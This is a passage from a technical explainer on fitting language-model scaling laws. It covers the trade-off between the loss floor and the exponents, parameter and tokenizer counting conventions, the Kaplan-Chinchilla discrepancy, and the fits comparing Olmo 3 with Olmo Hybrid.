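In the table, fits with a higher floor also tend to have a higher data exponent. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model is so large that its size term is negligible, and compare two possible laws for its loss, with D in units of 10 billion tokens:

- low floor, shallow decline: L = 1.80 + 0.60/D^0.30
- high floor, steep decline: L = 1.90 + 0.505/D^0.40

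| Training tokens | Low floor, shallow decline | High floor, steep decline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.400 | 2.405 |
| 20 billion | 2.287 | 2.283 |
| 40 billion | 2.196 | 2.190 |
| 80 billion | 2.122 | 2.120 |
| 160 billion | 2.061 | 2.067 |
| 1 trillion | 1.951 | 1.980 |
| 10 trillion | 1.876 | 1.932 |

From 10 to 160 billion tokens, the two laws differ by at most about 0.006 nats, which is less than one colour step in the recovered Chinchilla data. Someone with five runs in this range could hardly tell which law was right. At 10 trillion tokens, the gap is 0.056 nats. The first law reaches a loss of 1.90 at about 3.9 trillion tokens, while the second never reaches it.

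The two curves look alike because runs over a short range mainly determine a curve's height and slope. When the loss is plotted against ln D, its slope is −βR, where R is the reducible loss. Raising the floor makes R smaller, but raising β can compensate. At 40 billion tokens, βR is 0.119 for the first law and 0.116 for the second. The curvature, β²R, is 30 per cent larger for the second law and so distinguishes the two, but measuring it requires very precise losses or a wide range of token counts.

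The size exponent can trade off against the floor in the same way. In the Chinchilla fits it changes from 0.324 to 0.352, much less than the data exponent does.

Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped this trade-off for a simulated law with a single power-law term. The combinations of E, A and α that fitted the data well formed a long, curved band. For each of four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, they looked for laws that fitted at least as well as the one from the usual grid search. They then compared the laws' predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for reaching the same loss. The imperfect grid search accounts for some of that range.

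Taking E out of the fit is one way to weaken the trade-off. Videau and colleagues formed pairs of runs in which one run had at least as much of both resources as the other and a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E, so they fitted the law's other constants to the differences and then estimated E from the loss that the fitted terms left unexplained. On two data sets, this reduced most of the additive law's extrapolation errors. They attribute much of the original error to the poorly determined floor. The method also gives more weight to the most extreme runs, which may account for some of the improvement.

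### Leaving the floor out

Some researchers fit a pure power law, which amounts to setting E to zero. Barkeshli's group tested the effect on six open language models of different sizes from the Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out E nearly halved the size exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

Fitting a pure power law to a loss curve that has a floor gives an exponent that is too small. On a plot of ln L against ln N, a pure power law is a straight line whose slope is minus its exponent. If the true curve has exponent α and floor E, its slope at any point is −α(L − E)/L. The fitted exponent is therefore α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, (L − E)/L. If half the loss is reducible, the fitted exponent is half the true one. The reducible share falls as models grow, so the fitted exponent also depends on which model sizes are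 included.

Henighan's group reported a size exponent of about 0.07 for language from a fit without a floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect that this value is too low for the same reason. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are not comparable.

Subtracting an assumed floor and fitting a straight line to the remaining loss is also risky. For a model of Chinchilla's size and token count, Besiroglu's refit gives a reducible loss of 0.157 nats. Czech's group changed the objective and got floors that differ by half that amount.

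### Changing the parameter counts

The inputs to a fit can be uncertain too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares the parameter counts that Hoffmann's group listed for 50 models with counts calculated from the models' designs. Counts from the standard transformer formula differed from all 50 listed counts, by 3.6 to 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which counts five attention matrices per layer instead of four, matched 44 of the 50.

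The researchers refitted the law with the listed counts and with both sets of calculated counts, using Besiroglu's software. None of the five fitted numbers changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio varied least with compute under the standard formula.

They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would break the result:

- **Multiplying every count by the same factor** changed A but hardly affected α. If all the counts are c times too high, multiplying A by c^α leaves the size term exactly as it was. The best ratio of tokens to parameters changed, but it still did not depend on compute.
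- **Adding the same number to every count** had a much larger effect. As the added number went from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897. Adding 40 million nearly doubles the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, and barely changes the largest. The models then seem to span a narrower range of sizes, and the same fall in loss needs a larger exponent.
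- **Stretching or compressing the range of sizes** on a logarithmic scale divided α by the stretching factor and had no consistent effect on E.
- **Adding random errors** mainly widened the uncertainty ranges.

In all four tests, B and β showed little or no consistent trend. The researchers conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice about dividing compute. Their evidence supports this for the three plausible sets of parameter counts. But when they added a constant to the counts or stretched their range, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rose or fell with compute instead of staying near 20.

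The result is less reassuring for comparing floors and exponents, because the additive distortion more than doubled α and moved E by 0.33 nats, about four times the size term of a 70-billion-parameter model. Real choices about how to count parameters can have a similar effect. For example, leaving out embedding parameters, as Kaplan's group did, removes a larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

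### How large a difference between families must be

Czech's group fitted the Chinchilla runs, which come from a single model family, with two different fitting objectives. One gave a floor of 1.83 and a data exponent of 0.41, and the other gave 1.91 and 0.46. Differences of this size between two architectures' fits are therefore weak evidence that the architectures differ, even if the bootstrap intervals do not overlap.

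A difference between two families should count as evidence only if it is larger than the spread that one family shows under reasonable fitting choices. The team can measure that spread by refitting both families with Huber and squared-error penalties, on L and on ln L, with and without outliers, and with and without the smallest runs. Each refit should treat both families the same way. A new objective may raise both floors together, so the difference between them could be more stable than either floor. If the difference changes sign between refits, the runs are not enough to determine which family has the lower floor or the larger exponent.

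Predicted losses within the range of the training runs are safer to compare than the fitted constants, because laws with very different constants nearly agree there. Another option is to fit both families with the same exponents, so that a change in one family's exponents cannot be mistaken for a change in its floor.

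## What must be the same before two families can be compared?

A fair comparison of two model families keeps everything the same except the design under test, or converts the results to common units. Any remaining mismatch affects the fitted numbers and can look like a difference between the designs. This is why the comparison of Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid uses a matched setup.

| What to match | What a mismatch distorts | Remedy |
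|---|---|---|
| Evaluation text | Mainly E | Score both families on the same passages, with the same length of context |
| Tokenizer | E, A and B, and in practice sometimes the exponents | Use one tokenizer, or convert to bits per byte |
| Parameter counting | A alone if the counts differ by a constant factor; α, A and E if one count leaves out embeddings | Count all parameters in both families |
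| Compute counting | a, b and any claimed saving in compute | Count the operations of each architecture |
| Learning-rate schedule | The exponents and E, if the schedule's effect varies with scale | Use the same schedule, fitted to the length of each run |
| Hyperparameter tuning | The exponents, if some sizes are better tuned than others | Tune both families equally well at every size |
| Range of N and D | All five numbers | Train both families on the same grid of sizes and token counts |

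### Evaluation text

Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a model's loss depends on the text used to test it. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) released more than 4,000 checkpoints (saved copies) from 22 transformers of different widths and depths. For the models with about 500 million parameters or more, it measured the loss on four collections of web text. Switching collections shifted every model's loss by about the same amount and did not change the models' ranking.

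Adding a constant to every loss changes only E, the loss floor, so floors measured on different texts are not comparable, though the exponents may be. The four collections were all web text, and switching to computer code or another language could change more than the floor.

### Converting between tokenizers

Loss per token also depends on how much text a token covers. Suppose one new token covers as much text as r old ones, and the tokenizer has no other effect on the model. The model then gives any passage the same total probability as before, but spreads the same number of nats over fewer tokens. The loss per token becomes r times as large, and D_old = r·D_new. Substituting both into the additive law gives

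L_new = rE + rA/N^α + rB/(r·D_new)^β = rE + rA/N^α + r^(1−β)·B/D_new^β

E and A grow by a factor of r, and B by a factor of r^(1−β). The exponents stay the same.

Bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, avoids the problem. If T is the average number of bytes per token, then

bits per byte = L/(T·ln 2)

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, measured T on English web text. It was 1.01 bytes per token for single characters, 4.57 for the Llama 3 tokenizer, and 6.16 for SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. A loss of 2.00 nats per token at 4.57 bytes per token is 0.63 bits per byte. At 6.16 bytes per token, the same loss per byte would be 2.70 nats per token. The 0.70-nat difference comes from the tokenizer alone, and it is more than four times the reducible loss of a model like Chinchilla.

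The next table applies the conversion to Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla law, on the assumption that the original tokens averaged 4.57 bytes.

| Number | Tokens of 4.57 bytes | Tokens of 6.16 bytes | Bits per byte, data in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 2.449 | 0.574 |
| A | 482 | 650 | 152 |
| α | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| B | 2,085 | 2,520 | 1,148 |
| β | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

In the last column, D is in bytes, and B has been rescaled for that change too. If we converted the losses but left D in tokens, B would still depend on the tokenizer.

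The conversion also predicts how much text to train a model on. When D is in bytes, the condition for the best split of compute between parameters and data, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, is the same for every tokenizer. If α and β are nearly equal, the best number of bytes per parameter is nearly constant, while the best number of tokens per parameter depends on the tokenizer.

Limisiewicz and colleagues found this pattern by training 988 models that read raw bytes and group them into segments of adjustable length, and 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. For English, the best ratio stayed near 60 bytes per non-embedding parameter. That is about 13 tokens per parameter at 4.57 bytes per token, and about 10 at 6.16 bytes per token.

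Their results also show where the simple conversion fails. SuperBPE did worse than the Llama 3 tokenizer at all eight compute budgets, even though its longer tokens let the model read more text with the same compute. If longer tokens had no other effect, they would always give better results at a fixed budget. The researchers suggest that shorter tokens help because the model then does more computation on each passage.

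The ranking of tokenizers can also change with scale. Disabling 90 per cent of the Llama 3 vocabulary shortened the average token to 3.71 bytes. Compared with the full vocabulary, this gave a loss 0.018 bits per byte higher at 10^19 FLOPs but 0.001 lower at 2×10^21. The second difference is tiny, but the trend fitted to all the runs also favours shorter tokens at larger budgets. A difference in exponents between two families with different tokenizers may therefore come from the tokenizers, and converting units cannot remove it.

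Measuring loss in bits per byte makes floors comparable. Using a formula for the loss at the best split, Limisiewicz's team estimated a floor of 0.703 (95 per cent interval 0.688 to 0.718) for models that read bytes and 0.680 (0.618 to 0.741) for models with ordinary tokenizers. The intervals overlap, so there is no clear difference. The team also gave every model 8,192 bytes of context. A fixed number of tokens would have given models with longer tokens more text to predict from.

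### Counting parameters

The Chinchilla refits with distorted parameter counts showed that multiplying every count by the same constant changes little besides the coefficient A. The effect of leaving out embeddings depends on how fast they grow compared with the rest of the model.

The number of embedding parameters is proportional to the model's width, the length of the vector it uses for each token. The other parameters grow with depth times width squared, or roughly width cubed if the model keeps its proportions as it grows. Embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of the rest. If N is the number of non-embedding parameters, the total is

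N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted this formula to the Chinchilla model designs and obtained ω ≈ 47,491.

Now suppose that the true size term is A/N_total^α, but a researcher plots the loss against N. Increasing N by one per cent increases N_total by less than one per cent, because the embeddings grow more slowly. If embeddings make up a share s of the total, the apparent size exponent at that point is

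α_apparent = α(1 − 2s/3)

The exponent approaches α/3 for tiny models, where nearly all parameters are embeddings, and α for very large ones. The table gives values for Besiroglu's refit, where α = 0.348. Its last column uses Pearce and Song's formula for how fast the best N appears to grow with compute C when both exclude embeddings.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings, share of total | Apparent α | Apparent a |
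|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.35 | 0.52 |

With all parameters counted, a is 0.51 at every size. Two families that follow the same law can therefore appear to have different exponents if they cover different model sizes or have different vocabulary sizes.

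Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. Kaplan's group left out embeddings because the results for models of different depths then followed a more consistent trend. Either convention can work for large models, where the two counts nearly agree.

### Counting compute

The additive law contains N and D but not C, so an error in counting compute does not change the five fitted constants, but it does affect the allocation exponents and any estimate of how much compute one family saves over another.

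In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested counting the attention operations that 6ND leaves out. This raised the compute estimates for their models by 10 to 21 per cent. Because the increase was similar at all model sizes, the exponent *a* barely changed, from 0.497 to 0.505. However, the optimal model size extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget rose from 77 to 94 billion parameters.

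The formula 6ND is a less reliable estimate of training compute when the models differ in design. McLeish and colleagues wrote their own function for counting operations because 6ND did not capture the differences between very wide and very narrow transformers. *ArchSpace* (2026) puts compute into the law itself by measuring model scale as training FLOPs per token instead of the number of parameters. A and α then describe how loss falls with compute per token, so they are not comparable with values fitted to parameter counts.

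### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known conflict between two scaling laws came largely from mismatches of this kind. Kaplan found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann found C^0.50. Gundlach and colleagues give Kaplan's rule as N = 3.6×10^-6·C^0.73 for parameters and D = 4.6×10^4·C^0.27 for tokens. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the rule gives about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

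Pearce and Song showed that Chinchilla's law can produce an exponent like Kaplan's. They used the law to simulate training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings, which is about the range Kaplan's group had studied. They then found the best model size at each compute budget, leaving embeddings out of both N and C, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu's constants and 0.74 with Chinchilla's published constants.

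A check of the result used five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were left out.

Kaplan's group also found that loss falls with compute as C^-0.057, compared with C^-0.178 in Besiroglu's refit of Chinchilla. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the reducible loss. When Pearce and Song fitted their simulated curves without an irreducible-loss term, as Kaplan's group had done, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069, close to Kaplan's.

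Porian and colleagues instead reproduced Kaplan's experiment and corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's group had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The adjustment had lowered the exponent to 0.73.

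| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Count the output layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

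The last column extrapolates the RefinedWeb results. Each correction addressed a different problem:

- **The output layer.** This final layer turns the model's vectors into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left it out of both model size and compute. In Porian's models, that lowered the count by 8 per cent for the largest and 94 per cent for the smallest.
- **Warmup.** Training usually begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The best run for a small model could be shorter than that, so small models needed extra tokens just to get past the warmup. Porian's team used as many warmup tokens as the model had parameters.
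- **Learning-rate decay.** Hoffmann's group had suspected that the disagreement came from Kaplan's failure to match the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run. Correcting this changed a by only 0.03.
- **Optimizer tuning.** With Kaplan's batch size, the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian's team chose the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimizer setting separately for each model size. This brought a to Hoffmann's value, even though the team had gone back to a constant learning rate.

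The team also closely reproduced Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, getting 0.717 when they kept the tuned optimizer but restored the long warmup and left out the output layer.

Barkeshli and colleagues found a similar pattern with two-layer transformers that read 100 tokens at a time. With embeddings counted, the ratio a/b was about 0.94, near the Chinchilla value of 1. Without them, a was 0.742, close to Kaplan's 0.73, but b was 0.386, well above his 0.27. These exponents add up to 1.13, although they should add up to 1 if C = 6ND. Both analyses used the same learning-rate schedule.

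All three groups agree that how parameters are counted matters, but they disagree about how much of the gap it explains. Pearce and Song consider parameter counting at small scale the main cause. In Porian's RefinedWeb experiments, counting the output layer accounts for 0.13 of the total change of 0.34, and warmup and tuning account for about 0.10 each. The estimates differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian's team began with 0.88. Pearce and Song also tested much smaller models, in which embeddings make up most of the parameters, and did not examine warmup length.

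Tuning also mattered in Pearce and Song's experiments. With all parameters counted, choosing the best learning rate for each model instead of using one rate for all lowered a from 0.58 to 0.49. Barkeshli's group suggests that learning-rate schedules and other training choices may matter more in deeper models than in their two-layer ones.

### Schedules and tuning

Two families need the same learning-rate schedule to be compared, even though learning-rate decay barely affects a. Since a = β/(α+β), it stays the same if α and β change by the same factor. Porian's team found that decay lowered the loss substantially, helped more as compute increased, and seemed to make the loss fall faster. If only one family used decay, its architecture could appear better.

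*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) offers theoretical support for the idea that the learning-rate schedule affects the exponents. It studies a simplified learning problem that can be solved mathematically. In that problem, the avoidable error falls strictly faster with more data when the learning rate decays exponentially than when it stays constant. This may not hold for language models.

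Poor tuning raises the loss most at small scale. In Porian's experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Lourie and colleagues also found that larger models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. A badly tuned family can appear to improve unusually fast with scale because its small models do worse than they would with good tuning.

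Tuning only the small models can also distort the law. *Chimera* (2026), a study of image-generating models, chose one learning rate on a small model and reused it for the whole family. Some of the larger models then had sudden jumps in loss, and the fitted law overestimated the best model size and underestimated the best amount of training data.

A new architecture is also at a disadvantage if it uses settings tuned for transformers. *ArchSpace* avoids this by training each combination of model scale and token count with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, then fitting the law to the lowest loss from each grid. This takes a lot of compute. Porian's team tuned only models of up to 108 million parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, and extrapolated the best settings to larger models. The tuning used slightly more compute than one of their scaling experiments.

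The rule for setting initial weights and learning rates as models get wider may matter too. Barkeshli's group found a mean size exponent of about 0.35 with the standard rule and 0.5 with an alternative called maximal update parameterization. Their two sets of experiments also differed in context length and batch size, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Which runs to include

*Gemstones* shows how much a fitted law can change when researchers vary only the selection of runs or one training setting. McLeish's team trained models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, mostly at a constant learning rate. They estimated the allocation exponent a from training curves and by fitting the additive law directly.

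| Runs used | a, training curves | a, direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| All main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

On the same runs, the two methods' estimates differ by 0.24, about as much as Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents do. The direct fit was less sensitive to the choice of runs and settings. The experiments in the last two rows covered only about the first 100 billion tokens, so the second row is the fairer baseline for them. Compared with that baseline, halving the learning rate had little effect on the training-curve estimate, while lowering the rate to zero at the end of training raised it by 0.10.

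Two families with equal parameter counts are still not fully matched if their models have different ratios of depth to width. Deeper models reached a lower loss than wider ones for the same compute, but wider models did better for the same training time on the team's hardware. The better shape can therefore depend on whether the budget is measured in compute or training time.

In one test, the team picked five *Gemstones* models that resembled five Chinchilla models in size and proportions, and used checkpoints with nearly the same token counts. The direct fits to all the data had given a = 0.697 for *Gemstones* and 0.513 for Chinchilla. On the matched runs, they gave 0.632 and 0.612. The difference shrank from 0.18 to 0.02, so most of the original difference between the families may have come from which models and token counts each fit included. With only five models per family, the close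 agreement could be partly luck.

The range of runs also affects the fitted floor and coefficients. When Porian's team fitted loss against compute, adding one low-compute measurement lowered the floor from 2.01 to 1.78 nats, and a second lowered it to 1.68. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the coefficient A was 4.26 million with one way of choosing model sizes and token counts and 239 with another, on the same Wikipedia text.

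## What did the fits to Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid show?

Merrill and colleagues fitted the additive law to three families of small models, and one of these designs became the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid. They concluded that the hybrid learns more from each training token than the transformer. Their runs support this well at the scales they trained. However, two fits lead to different conclusions about what happens at larger scales and which of the law's five fitted constants the architecture changes.

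### Seven sizes and five measurements per run

The first family is the Olmo 3 transformer, in which every layer uses attention to read from earlier tokens. The second replaces all the attention with Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a linear recurrent network. A GDN layer has a fixed-size memory, and at each token it fades the old contents, erases part of them and adds new information. The third family is the hybrid, which repeats a pattern of three GDN layers and one attention layer.

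All three families had the same training data, optimizer settings, batch-size rule and evaluation text. The team trained seven sizes of each family, labelled 60, 100, 190, 370, 600 and 760 million and 1 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter. This gives 35 points per family. The loss is an average over 11 collections of held-out text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and code.

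Hoffmann's group needed a separate run for every token count, but Merrill's team got five loss measurements from one run. After a warmup, the learning rate stays constant until shortly before the first measurement. It then falls to zero over 5 per cent of the tokens, and the team records the loss. The rate goes back up, and the same run continues to the next measurement, where the rate falls again. The learning rate doesn't depend on the run's final length, so each measurement resembles the end of a complete shorter run. This method needs 160 tokens per parameter in total, compared with 310 for five separate runs.

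The team matched the families by depth, width and number of heads, which left their parameter counts unequal because GDN layers are larger. The "370 million" hybrid has 523 million parameters, while the transformer with the same label has 371 million. At the "1 billion" label, the hybrid has 1,482 million and the transformer has 1,279 million. Comparing models by label would therefore favour the hybrid. The fits avoid this by using the actual counts.

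### The free fits

The team first estimated all five numbers separately for each family, using the Huber penalty on log loss and many starting points. They obtained 95 per cent intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

| Number | Transformer | Hybrid | Pure GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) |
| A | 108.83 (21.2 to 448.7) | 71.14 (24.8 to 145.3) | 36.24 (19.0 to 113.3) |
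| α | 0.252 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.226 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.183 (0.14 to 0.26) |
| B | 83.45 (29.6 to 495.0) | 81.72 (37.4 to 219.6) | 102.72 (52.1 to 214.8) |
| β | 0.213 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.219 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.227 (0.19 to 0.26) |
| a | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.68) | 0.49 (0.41 to 0.64) | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.65) |

In every row, all three intervals overlap. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built both 7B models, acknowledged in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that the differences between coefficients are not statistically conclusive, although the estimates favour the hybrid.

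The curves fit closely. R², the share of the variation in loss that the law accounts for, is above 0.997 for each family, and the errors are within about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of a loss of 2.5 is 0.025 nats, and the differences between the families are only a few times larger.

In the range of the runs, the hybrid's lead in the free fits comes from the data term. At 20 billion tokens, that term is 0.53 nats for the transformer and 0.45 for the hybrid. For a model with a billion parameters, the floor and the size term together come to 2.24 nats for the transformer and 2.26 for the hybrid. The two values of B are nearly equal, but the exponents differ slightly, so comparing B alone would miss the difference in the data terms.

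Parameter counting may explain some of the difference in α. The team says its parameter counts exclude the embeddings and the output layer, but its formula subtracts only the embeddings, and the listed counts include the output layer. That layer makes up 67 per cent of the listed parameters in the smallest transformer and 53 per cent in the smallest hybrid, but about 15 per cent in the largest models. Without it, the transformers would span a 57-fold range of sizes instead of 22-fold, and the hybrids 37-fold instead of 20-fold. If the fits used the listed counts, excluding the output layer would lower the transformer's α more than the hybrid's. A rough estimate that keeps the loss floors unchanged gives an α of 0.19 for both.

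The predicted losses are much less uncertain than the coefficients. The next table shows the losses the free fits predict when each family splits its compute optimally between model size and training data. The last column gives the 95 per cent interval for the hybrid's loss minus the transformer's.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Hybrid | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
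| 10^19 | 3.12 | 3.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

Up to 10^20 FLOPs, where there are runs on both sides, the intervals for the difference in loss exclude zero and the hybrid is better. This is the study's firmest result. The largest runs used a little over 10^21 FLOPs. At 10^22, the hybrid's predicted advantage is 0.042 nats, but the interval includes zero, so the fits don't establish which architecture would be better.

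### Fixing both exponents at 0.22

To get narrower intervals, the team set α and β to 0.22 for all three families and estimated only E, A and B. The value 0.22 is the mean of the six exponents from the free fits. R² hardly changed (from 0.9976 to 0.9975 for the transformer), so the runs are compatible with common exponents.

The paper contains two slightly different sets of results for this fit, one in the main text and one in an appendix table.

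| Number | Transformer, main text | Hybrid, main text | Transformer, appendix | Hybrid, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.569 (1.54 to 1.60) | 1.597 (1.58 to 1.61) | 1.55 (1.52 to 1.58) | 1.58 (1.56 to 1.59) |
| A | 71.8 | 70.1 | 66.63 (61.9 to 69.4) | 65.09 (62.8 to 67.3) |
| B | 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0) | 83.7 (80.2 to 87.1) | 94.85 (89.3 to 101.4) | 83.65 (79.9 to 87.0) |

The appendix values agree better with the free fits than the main-text values do. For a transformer with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the appendix values give a loss of 2.76 nats, compared with 2.77 from the free fit and 2.83 from the main-text values. The comparison between architectures is much the same with either set.

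The transformer's and the hybrid's intervals for B no longer overlap, while those for E and A still do. The team therefore describes the lower B as the hybrid's one robust advantage.

In the free fits, the transformer has the highest floor and pure GDN the lowest. Sharing the exponents reverses this order, with the transformer at 1.55, the hybrid at 1.58 and pure GDN at 1.61. The team concludes that the hybrid's lower floor in the free fit was probably a fitting artefact.

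The size of each shift supports that reading, because E can trade off against the exponents:

| Family | Change in α | Change in E |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 to 0.22 | 1.65 to 1.55 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 to 0.22 | 1.60 to 1.58 |
| Pure GDN | 0.183 to 0.22 | 1.46 to 1.61 |

The further the fit moved α, the further E moved in the same direction, so the free-fit floors are mostly a by-product of the free-fit exponents. But the order of the floors under shared exponents could also be an artefact, because if the architectures have different size exponents, forcing them to be equal creates a false difference between the floors. The transformer's and the hybrid's intervals for E overlap in both fits, so it is unclear which has the lower floor. With shared exponents, pure GDN's interval (1.59 to 1.62) lies above the transformer's (1.52 to 1.58), but that separation depends on the assumed exponents.

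### How much the narrow intervals mean

The interval for B in the shared-exponent fit assumes that both exponents are exactly 0.22 in both families, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the exponents. The free fits allow β to be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.30 for the transformer and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the hybrid.

With the same β for both models, the transformer's B is 13 per cent higher than the hybrid's. At 20 billion tokens, raising the hybrid's β by just 0.005 would lower its data term by about as much as this difference in B does. The free fits have nearly equal values of B and a β that is 0.006 higher for the hybrid. The same runs can therefore be described as giving the hybrid either a lower B and the same β, or the same B and a slightly higher β. The hybrid's percentage advantage in the data term grows with the number of tokens only under the second description.

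The shared-exponent fit also cannot show that the exponents are independent of architecture, because the team assumed this before fitting. The evidence for it comes from the free fits, where the exponents are statistically indistinguishable. That evidence is weak because the intervals are at least about 0.1 wide, so differences large enough to matter would go undetected.

A less extreme method would estimate one α and one β from all the families together, and re-estimate them in every bootstrap sample so that the intervals for B include the uncertainty about the common exponents. This method would also let α and β differ from each other, which the fit at 0.22 does not.

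The team's bootstrap also resampled each family's 35 points as if they were independent, though they came from only seven runs. The five points from one run share starting weights, the order of training data and any flaw in the settings for that model size. If all five had the same error, the 35 points would carry about as much information as seven, and a standard error could be too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2.

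This may affect B less than E and A. An error that raises all five losses in a run by the same amount mainly affects the size term and the floor, while B depends on how the loss falls during the run. An error that grows during training would still distort B. Resampling whole runs would account for both kinds of error, but the intervals would be rough with only seven runs.

### Converting a lower B into tokens

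If E and A are equal, the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss is proportional to B^(1/β). With β = 0.22, the power is 4.55. The hybrid's B is 12 per cent lower than the transformer's, so the transformer would need

(94.9/83.7)^4.55 ≈ 1.77

times as many tokens. The saving is therefore 43 per cent of the tokens, much more than the 12 per cent difference in B. The uncertainty grows in the same way. Comparing the nearest ends of the two intervals for B gives a factor of 1.09, and comparing the farthest ends gives 3.0.

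But E and A differ between the two architectures in this fit. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the main-text values put the hybrid's floor 0.028 nats above the transformer's and its size term 0.012 nats below, so these two terms together make the hybrid's loss 0.016 nats higher. At 20 billion tokens, the hybrid's lower B makes its data term 0.061 nats smaller than the transformer's, so its predicted loss is well below the transformer's. At 5.9 trillion tokens, its data term is only 0.017 nats smaller, and the two predicted losses are about equal.

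This matters because 7 billion parameters and 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens is what Ai2 actually trained. For the transformer, the main-text values give

1.569 + 71.8/(7×10^9)^0.22 + 94.9/(5.93×10^12)^0.22 = 1.569 + 0.490 + 0.147 = 2.206

and for the hybrid, with 5.5 trillion tokens,

1.597 + 70.1/(7×10^9)^0.22 + 83.7/(5.5×10^12)^0.22 = 1.597 + 0.478 + 0.132 = 2.207.

The table sets these beside the observed losses and the predictions that the team reported from its free fits.

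| Source of the loss | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Hybrid's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.17 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| Free fits | 2.16 | 2.14 | 0.02 |
| Shared exponents, main text | 2.21 | 2.21 | none |
| Shared exponents, appendix | 2.15 | 2.16 | none |

The fit that gives the hybrid a "robust" advantage in B predicts no advantage for the finished hybrid model. It predicts that the transformer eventually pulls ahead, because the benefit of the hybrid's lower B shrinks as D grows while its higher loss floor remains. For models of this size, the predicted crossover is at about 8 trillion tokens with the main-text values and 3.5 trillion with the appendix values. The free fits predicted the actual results much more accurately, although their coefficients do not establish a statistical difference between the architectures.

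One pair of finished models is limited evidence, and the two runs were less closely matched than the small ones. Olmo 3 7B used an earlier data mix and an improvised piecewise learning-rate schedule. The hybrid used the improved mix from Olmo 3 32B and a standard cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls smoothly. These differences may account for part of the 0.03 nats, although the team also tried the older mix with the hybrid in preliminary runs and saw similar trends early in training.

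### Checks on 7B and 32B models

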